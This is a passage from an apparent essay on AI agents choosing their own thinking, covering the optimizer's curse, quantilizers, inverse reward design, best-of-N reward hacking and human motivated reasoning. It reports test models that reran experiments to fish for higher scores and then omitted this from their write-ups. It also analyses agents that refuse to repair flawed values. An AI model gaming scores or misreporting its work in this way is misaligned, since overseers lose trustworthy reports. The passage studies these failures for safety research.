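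The regress prevents repair if the error also affects how the agent reads the evidence. A man who overrates his own judgement may blame every bad result on luck, and then he will not learn of his mistake from more bad results.

Repair also fails if the designers consider the agent's values themselves wrong. Suppose they offer the diamond-maker a new evaluator that doesn't count fakes. The AI predicts that it would make 100 diamonds with the new evaluator and 10,000 fakes without it. Its present values count fakes as diamonds, so by those values the repair would be a loss of 9,900. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or change its own code, in ways that preserve how it thinks in that respect. One of its examples is an agent that values only paperclips, which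 shows that stability preserves bad values as well as good ones.

Even an agent willing to repair its evaluator can go wrong if it considers too many replacements. It scores possible replacements with its current evaluator, just as it scores plans, so some may look excellent only because of errors in that evaluator. Hebbar's argument against searching all options for the one that scores highest therefore also applies to the search for a better evaluator.

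### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent could avoid the conflict over fakes by aiming at what its designers meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The agent only needs to recognize situations the designer didn't consider, even if it can't tell whether the reward function is wrong in them.

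In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her training maps. The robot then meets lava, which the reward function doesn't penalize because Alice never considered it.

Let w be a set of weights that says how good or bad each type of terrain really is. Let φ be the average amount of each terrain the robot would cross on the training maps if it followed Alice's stated reward. The robot's belief about w is then

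P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is its belief beforehand, β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) allows for how well the other rewards she might have written would have done. The training maps contain no lava, so the robot would have crossed none whatever she had written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both exp(β w·φ) and Z(w). The robot learns about grass and dirt but stays as unsure about lava as it was before.

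This uncertainty matters only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose a short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, a detour takes 10 steps, and each step lowers the score by 1. The robot treats crossing the lava as equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or 100. The short route scores −4 on average and the detour −10, so a robot that chooses by average score drives into the lava, just as it would if it took Alice's reward literally. The researchers' robot instead compares the worst cases, which are −104 and −10, and takes the detour.

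Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it could perceive lava as a separate type of terrain. In another test, one sensor misread lava as grass and another misread it as the target. The robot went to the real target, where the two sensors' readings matched.

In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and nobody had told it that lava existed. It still learned to avoid lava, but did worse when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. This program sometimes labelled lava as the target, which kept the robot from recognising that the square was unfamiliar.

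The method would help with fake diamonds if the trainers had rewarded the AI in a setting that had no fakes. "Make diamonds" and "make clear, brilliant stones" would have produced the same behaviour there, so the reward is equally good evidence for both. A plan to make 10,000 fakes is worth 10,000 if the trainers meant any brilliant stone and nothing if they meant diamonds. A plan to make 100 diamonds is worth 100 either way. An agent that compares worst cases would therefore make diamonds, while one that compares averages would make fakes.

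This caution also makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this. The robot's list of possible goals must also contain something close to the true one. Their model treats the designer's mistakes as random, and they leave systematic mistakes to future work. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones will reward them every time, and an agent with this model will conclude that the trainer wants pictures.

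### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" needs no model of how designers make mistakes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how it chooses an action. It starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It then ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10 percent or 1 percent.

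*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of why looking for errors in order to repair them can help, although the example was written about maximising. In it, a program can produce three outputs.

| Output | How often the program produces it | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Fooling | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

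An agent that maximises the score always picks the fooling output, which has a true value of 0.4. An agent that ignores the scores and takes whatever the program produces gets an average true value of 0.743. A quantilizer that samples from the top half picks the fooling output 4 percent of the time and the good one 96 percent of the time, so its average is 0.88.

Taylor also proved a limit on the harm. Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, q the fraction of actions that the quantilizer samples from, and Q(a) the probability that it takes action a. It can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. If c(a) is the harm that the evaluator overlooks, and this is never negative, then

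Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth therefore does, on average, at most ten times as much unforeseen harm as someone acting in the ordinary way. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. The table applies the method to the set of plans in which one in a thousand is a fooling input.

| Fraction q sampled from | Share of choices that are fooling inputs | Average worth of the chosen plan |
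|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.23 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 |

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer does well even though it can't recognise fooling inputs. But the table assumes that fooling inputs are worthless rather than harmful. If each one did 1,000 units of damage, an agent that chose ordinary plans at random would lose 1 on average, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would lose about 8.8. The guarantee is reassuring only if ordinary behaviour is already quite safe.

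Turner objected to quantilizers by asking which distribution designers should start from and what fraction they should use. Turner also asked whether any fraction would consist mostly of plans that make lots of diamonds if every possible plan were equally likely to begin with.

Taylor suggests using human behaviour, which answers the last question because it doesn't treat all plans as equally likely, but this adds an assumption. *When to use quantilization* states it as a condition on the teacher, who may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. Suppose one in a hundred of the diamonds jewellers sell is fake and the score doesn't register the difference. If the fakes score highest because they are cheap, a quantilizer that samples from the top hundredth may make only fakes.

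Recent experiments partly answer the question about the fraction, using AI systems that produce several candidates and choose one by its score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of choosing, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This makes the best selection strength fairly easy to find if someone can measure the true reward.

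*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested ways of choosing among 75 candidates in AI systems that control robots. In one setting, robots completed their tasks safely 43.8 percent of the time without any selection, 48.7 percent when they took the top-scoring candidate, and 53.0 percent when they favoured high scores less strictly. Favouring high scores only slightly lost most of the gain. The best level of strictness varied between settings, so designers can't use one level for all of them.

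How much caution an agent needs also depends on which candidates its evaluator overrates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) found that, in simulations with 8,192 candidates, a cautious selection method picked unsafe outputs 15.2 percent of the time when set to low caution and 1.5 percent when set to high caution. When unsafe outputs were no more prone to large overestimates than safe ones, always choosing the top-scoring output avoided unsafe ones once there were 32 candidates.

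MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. An agent that samples from the top tenth at each of 20 decisions can make some sequences of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely as usual, even if each step looks normal.

MIRI is more optimistic about the risk that an agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser, since a maximiser's results would certainly be good enough. Arbital gives this as an example of an agent that isn't reflectively stable. A quantilizer avoids the problem if building a maximiser is very unusual, which may be true among people in general but is less true among AI engineers.

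A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that Taylor's most important result is a proof that quantilization is the best available method when designers know a safe way to behave but know nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a more radical approach that does without a utility function, because even a quantilizer relies on one. Neither approach corrects the evaluator, so a quantilizer still overrates the same plans after a thousand decisions.

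### What an agent doesn't learn by staying away

An agent that avoids an option may never find out that it misjudged that option. If you overrate a café, you go there and find out, but if you underrate it, you may never go. *Embedded Agency* describes this problem for an agent that wrongly concludes that an action would turn out badly, so it doesn't take the action and never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake.

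One remedy is for the agent to take every action with some small probability. If it faces similar situations often enough, it can eventually learn what its options are really worth. But this is a terrible rule for value-child, because following it would sooner or later lead him to let a friend operate on his brain.

Exploring in thought is usually safer than exploring through action, and a measure of how unfamiliar something is can guide it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique for making programs curious, which rewards them for finding things they can't yet predict. It turns the reward into a penalty, so that the program discounts high scores for unfamiliar outputs. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, this works better than taking the top score. An agent could use the same measure to avoid unfamiliar plans when deciding what to do and to seek them out when deciding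 what to check.

High scores also help an agent decide which plans to check. If one plan in a thousand is a fooling input, an agent has to check about 2,300 random plans to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. If it scores 10,000 plans and checks the ten highest, nearly all of those will be fooling inputs, because in the earlier example each fooling input scores 50 and the best of the other plans scores only about 5.4. Searching for the highest-scoring plans is therefore a very efficient way to find errors, as long as the agent doesn't act on the scores, even though it is the most dangerous way to choose a plan.

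Suppose that finding and repairing the error uses up 20 units of value. The repair raises the value of each later decision from 1.6 to 2.72, so the total gain exceeds 20 units after 18 decisions. An agent that considers only its next decision will never make the repair, because it counts a gain of only about 1.1.

The agent also needs a way of checking plans that doesn't share the error, such as a small trial, and it must be able to examine a plan without corrupting its judgement. It can safely study a misplaced decimal point, but perhaps not a hostile mind's arguments. The pensioner with the swindler's letter can ask someone at her bank to read it.

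If the diamond-maker made such a list, plans to make fakes would be at the top. These plans would pass every test the AI thought to run, because the fakes really would be cheap and the AI would value them. Its designers would notice the problem as soon as they read the list, but the AI has a reason to show it to them only if it cares what they meant.

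## What people and AI systems do when they choose their own thinking

People choose what to think about, and most know that their judgement is sometimes wrong. Turner cites them as working examples of reflective agents. Everyday life gives this some support, since most people who get a letter from a known swindler throw it away. But psychologists and economists have studied how people choose their thoughts when they would prefer one conclusion to another, and the results are less encouraging.

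### When people stop looking

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked volunteers to judge a student's intelligence from a set of cards containing mostly unflattering information. The volunteers turned over one card at a time and could stop once they had made up their minds. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted on the blog Decision Science News, volunteers who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

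Ditto and Lopez also gave volunteers a saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who got a bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate.

Some of this would make sense even for someone who only wanted the truth. Suppose one person in twenty has the deficiency and the test is right 90 percent of the time. Someone with a bad result has a 32 percent chance of being deficient, and someone with a good result has a 0.6 percent chance. A bad result leaves much more doubt, so repeating the test is more useful after a bad result than after a good one. This explanation fits the cards less well, because liking a student tells you little about how clever he is.

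Choosing when to stop looking at evidence can lead to a wrong verdict even if all the evidence is accurate. Suppose half of all students are clever, and each card is favourable with probability 0.6 for a clever student and 0.4 for the others. A teacher who likes all the students calls one clever as soon as the favourable cards lead by two, but doesn't call one dull until the unfavourable cards lead by six. This teacher will call 69 percent of the students clever.

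The same stopping rule doesn't harm a teacher who remembers how strong the evidence was. A lead of two favourable cards justifies 69 percent confidence that a student is clever, and a lead of six unfavourable cards justifies 8 percent. The average of these, weighted by how often each lead occurs, is 50 percent, as the trust condition requires. The first teacher goes wrong by trusting a hasty verdict as much as a careful one.

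This is an error by the teacher's own standards, and it is hard to foresee because there is no dangerous card to avoid and each decision to stop or continue can look reasonable. The experiments are therefore evidence against Turner's premise that an agent can predict which ways of thinking will fool it, at least for errors not caused by someone else's manipulation.

### Paying not to know

The robot in the grid took the money without asking its parents, because any answer would have committed it to the stethoscope. People sometimes avoid answers too. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews many studies in which people turned down free information that could have improved their decisions. It calls avoidance "active" only if the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free.

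In one of these studies, participants could find out whether they had either of two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid learning about the first, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most of them thought was more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of these, 23 percent said they were afraid of the result, which is about 4 percent of everyone tested. So most people in both studies did not try to avoid the news.

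People also do this in subtler ways. In another experiment, volunteers listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed the link, and nonsmokers did the opposite. Their behavior closely resembles the diamond-maker's choice of which argument about fakes to work through.

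People also recheck information that can't have changed. After the stock market had gone up, investors were more likely to log in to their accounts several times over a weekend, when the market was closed. A second look takes time and can't change any decision, so its value is negative by the usual definition. The investors presumably looked because it felt good.

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what the person values. Golman and colleagues regard the pleasure and pain of believing something as a legitimate part of a person's welfare. Someone who would rather not know, and accepts the consequences, makes no error by their own standards. Someone who avoids a test result but also wants to protect their partner from infection is in a harder position, because part of them wants a comfortable belief and part of them wants their partner to be safe. Turner's argument requires that no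 part of an agent seeks a high score for its own sake, and many people don't seem to meet that condition.

An experiment that paid people to be accurate gives clearer evidence of error. Participants read the papers of a court case, predicted how the judge would rule, and then tried to negotiate a settlement on behalf of one side. Those who were told their side before reading the papers made far more biased predictions than those who were told afterwards. They were also more likely to fail to settle, which cost them money.

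Reading the papers first works like the goal sealed in an envelope, because readers settle on a view of the evidence before they have any reason to prefer one. In the experiment, though, the researchers held back the information about sides, while a person deciding alone usually knows from the start which conclusion they would like.

### A mistake that pays

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) proposes a model in which some false beliefs make people better off. Someone who expects their investments to do well is happier today but invests less wisely. The paper defines the best beliefs as those that maximise a person's average well-being over time, counting both the enjoyment of looking forward and the results of their decisions.

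Under this definition, a little optimism usually leaves you better off. The pleasure grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the harm is tiny at first, because a small departure from the best choice barely affects the outcome. Suppose that exaggerating your chance of success by b percentage points adds b units of pleasure and loses b²/20 units through worse decisions. Exaggerating by 1 point then gains 1 unit and loses 0.05. The best exaggeration is 10 points, which gains 10 units and loses 5. At 20 points, the gain and loss cancel out.

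The people in the model neither choose this bias nor know about it. A hard-wired process sets their beliefs, and they act sensibly on them. The model can explain how an evaluator could stay wrong, but not what a reflective agent would do about it, because nobody in the model reflects on the bias. If the person in the example learned about the 10 points, correcting the bias would improve their decisions by 5 units but lower their well-being by 5 overall. Whether they have a reason to correct it depends on whether they care about the pleasure or only about the results.

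Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out optimistic and then think more carefully when a mistake would do more damage. They point out that weather forecasters and oddsmakers make very accurate predictions. This part of their account is more hopeful, and it fits Turner's view that an agent needs to avoid only the serious cases of the optimizer's curse. But in their model the true risks determine how carefully people think, whereas real people have to estimate those risks and may be optimistic about them too.

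These studies concern only what a person would count as an error, because people have no designers whose intentions could serve as a second standard. With AI systems, researchers can compare what a system scores highly with what its designers wanted.

### Searches that find the evaluator's mistakes

A translation program scores a possible translation by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each word and to ending the sentence there. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used an exact search to find a standard English-to-German program's highest-scoring output for each sentence. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, that output contained no words.

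This happens because every extra word multiplies the score by a number below 1. If a good translation has 20 words and each has a probability of 0.7, its score is at most 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. A program that assigns a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence before the first word will score an empty translation higher.

Ordinary translation programs avoid this because they keep only a few promising beginnings at each step and usually miss the highest-scoring output. On a common measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, Stahlberg and Byrne's program scored 30.3 with the ordinary search and 2.1 with the exact one. Engineers adopted the ordinary search to save computation, and it happened to protect the program from errors in its own scoring. The result is therefore strong evidence against exhaustive search, but it doesn't show whether a program would choose to limit its own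 search.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of damage builds up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller models to imitate it, and selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. For a program that takes the best of n answers, they measured its distance from ordinary behaviour as

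d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the true improvement closely followed the curve

improvement = d(α − βd),

where α reflects how informative the scores are at first and β reflects how quickly their errors take over. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, the decline can take a long time. If the peak comes at 1,000 answers, the improvement doesn't disappear until about 50 billion.

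The decline can be much faster when the evaluator scores unfamiliar material. *From Curiosity to Caution* had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and compared three ways of picking one. The first took the answer that a reward model scored highest. The second ignored that score and took the answer that was most familiar according to a second network, which had been trained to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The third combined the two. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the best number of answers, then at 512.

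| Way of choosing | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Most familiar | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

In the last column, the highest-scoring of the 512 answers was almost always wrong. Ignoring the score worked best on both of the harder tests, even though the second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems. The combination's accuracy depends on how much weight familiarity gets. On school mathematics, accuracy at 512 answers ranged from 72.5 percent with a low weight to 81.0 percent with a high one, and finding the best weight requires knowing the correct answers.

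*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that stronger selection can help at first and then do harm, but it can also help throughout, do harm from the start, or do harm at first and then help. An agent that tried a little selection therefore couldn't be sure from the result whether more would help or do harm.

Researchers have also sought better selection rules. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines whether a more careful rule could keep improving quality as computation increases. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged a rule by how often its answer beats an ordinary one head-to-head. They found that taking the best of many answers can still exploit the evaluator's errors under this measure, and proposed a variant that provably avoids this.

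In all these experiments, the researchers decided how many answers to score. The language model could not refuse the search or stop it early, and the selection program did not check whether a high score was a mistake. The experiments are good tests of what happens when a search uses a flawed evaluator, but they don't test what an agent would do if it could foresee the result.

An AI system that criticises and rewrites its own work comes a little closer to choosing its own lines of thought, because it evaluates its own thinking. The evidence is thin. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, which reports no experiments of its own, cites a finding that language models lose nearly 20 percent of their performance when they start with a poor approach, and that checking afterwards rarely recovers the loss. If that is typical, an agent would gain more from choosing a good line of thought at the start than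 from inspecting a bad one later.

### Teaching a model what a thought is worth

Some researchers have trained language models to make this choice, at least about how long to think. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their training on the value of computation. For each practice question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning. Every chain that ended in the right answer then received

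reward = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ ln l(z),

where x is the question, y is the right answer, z is the chain of reasoning, and l(z) is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the probability of the right answer, and the last is the price of the thinking, with γ set at 0.1. The model then learned from the chain with the highest reward for each question.

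For example, a chain of 100 tokens that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8 has a reward of 1.39 − 0.46 = 0.93. If the chain raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99, its reward is 0.04 − 0.46 = −0.42. The model therefore learns to think longer about questions it wouldn't otherwise get right.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that also learns from successful reasoning but ignores its length.

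| Model | Accuracy with earlier method | Accuracy with new reward | Tokens with earlier method | Tokens with new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 156.9 | 123.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 119.7 | 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157.4 | 114.4 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the models used 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens, and 36 to 37 percent fewer than models that were only given a few worked examples.

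The reward has no term for errors in an evaluator, and training works without one because the researchers supply the right answers. Training discards chains that lead to wrong answers, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them. It may also come to avoid some kinds of misleading thought without predicting that they would mislead it. But this protection depends on the answers being correct. If the researchers had mistakenly marked fake diamonds as correct, the same training would have taught the model to reach that conclusion in fewer words.

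The penalty on length could also discourage a model from checking its work. Doubling the length of a chain lowers its reward by 0.07. Suppose a check doubles the length and usually changes nothing, but sometimes catches an error and raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 2.2 to the reward. The check then raises the average reward only if it catches an error in more than about 3 percent of questions. The reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so a model could learn to skip a check that would prevent a rare disaster.

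Later methods mostly refine the penalty for longer reasoning. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) surveys rewards that penalise a model for missing a target length, or that penalise long reasoning more heavily on simple tasks. A model trained with the method in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) used 21 percent of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, compared with 50 percent for models trained to a fixed length. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to begin each response by choosing between no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning. This cut the average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and cut token use by 76 percent on a set of easier problems that the model hadn't trained on.

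These methods don't fully solve even the problem of how long to think. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an agent on a long task must decide at every turn whether to reason before acting.

*DeepJEPA* (2026) comes closer to including evaluator error in the objective. The program compares many possible plans by predicting what each action will lead to, and it can refine each prediction up to four times. It learns to refine a prediction when it estimates that doing so will make the prediction sufficiently more accurate. Ideally it would refine only when this improves the plan enough to justify the computation, but the training process can't observe that improvement. Refinement corrects errors in forecasting outcomes but not errors in valuing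 them, so it wouldn't stop the diamond-maker from wanting fakes.

The systems described so far mainly decide how much to think. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes one that decides what to think about, using a separate step to work out what to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, it did better than the alternative in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with more computation after agents without the extra step had levelled off. Its judgments of its own work were also more reliable than its component workers' confidence. This is good evidence that an agent can usefully choose its own thoughts. The benchmarks reward correct work, though, so the results don't show what such an agent would do if a worse line of thought led to a higher score.

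### Agents that choose their own experiments

AI systems that do research come closest to facing the diamond-maker's choice, because they decide which ideas to pursue and which experiments to run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way of training language models. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a method that human researchers had recently developed and that neither model had seen.

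GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjusting for how much its own method slowed training. Fable 5 made no real improvement. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up at all.

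A calculation shows why an agent that wanted a high score might prefer reruns to new ideas. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and trying a new idea takes as much computation as ten reruns. The idea has a one-in-ten chance of a real improvement of 5 and otherwise changes nothing. The agent has done one run and will report its best score.

| Next step | Expected best score | Expected real improvement |
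|---|---|---|
| Ten reruns of the same method | 1.59 | 0 |
| One new idea | 1.01 | 0.5 |

The reruns exploit the optimizer's curse on purpose. They are also a cheap proxy for progress, like the fake diamonds.

Both models foresaw the error and went ahead anyway, so reflection alone did not prevent it. If they were aiming at the score, this doesn't contradict Turner's argument, because that violates one of its premises. They may also have been following their instructions literally, since those asked them to beat a score. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Two models on one task are too few to show how common it is, but this is the clearest case in these experiments of an AI system choosing its next piece of work partly because it would produce a misleading result.

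Newer models showed a different weakness. They showed signs of remembering the human method, which was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Giving up early on a line of research that works is the kind of mistake the one-step rule leads to.

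Other tests of research agents measure ability more than motives. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. It argues that most benchmarks use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, unlike much real research. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports on a November 2026 benchmark of 25 research problems, in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and their own measures of success. All five models fell below the target. An agent that picks its own measure of success could pick one that makes its work look better than it is, but a low final mark doesn't show whether it did.

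### How to test the choice directly

Researchers could give an agent control over a search whose effects they already know. For example, in the school mathematics test, an agent could decide how many answers the reward model should score, up to 512. It would first see how often the highest-scoring answer was right on other questions when different numbers of answers were scored, so it could work out that scoring too many makes the chosen answer less likely to be right.

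One version would reward the agent for correct answers. If the hopeful view is right, this agent should stop near the peak, where about 79 percent of choices are correct, rather than use all 512 answers, where about 72 percent are. Another version would reward the agent only for the reward model's score. That agent should use all 512 answers, even though it has seen the same record. If the first agent also used all 512, it would be failing to use a warning about errors that reduce its own reward.

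A harder version would leave out the record and let the agent decide whether to use part of its budget to check the reward model. The answers it chose to check would show whether it looks for mistakes where finding one would change its choice, or mainly where it expects a favorable result.
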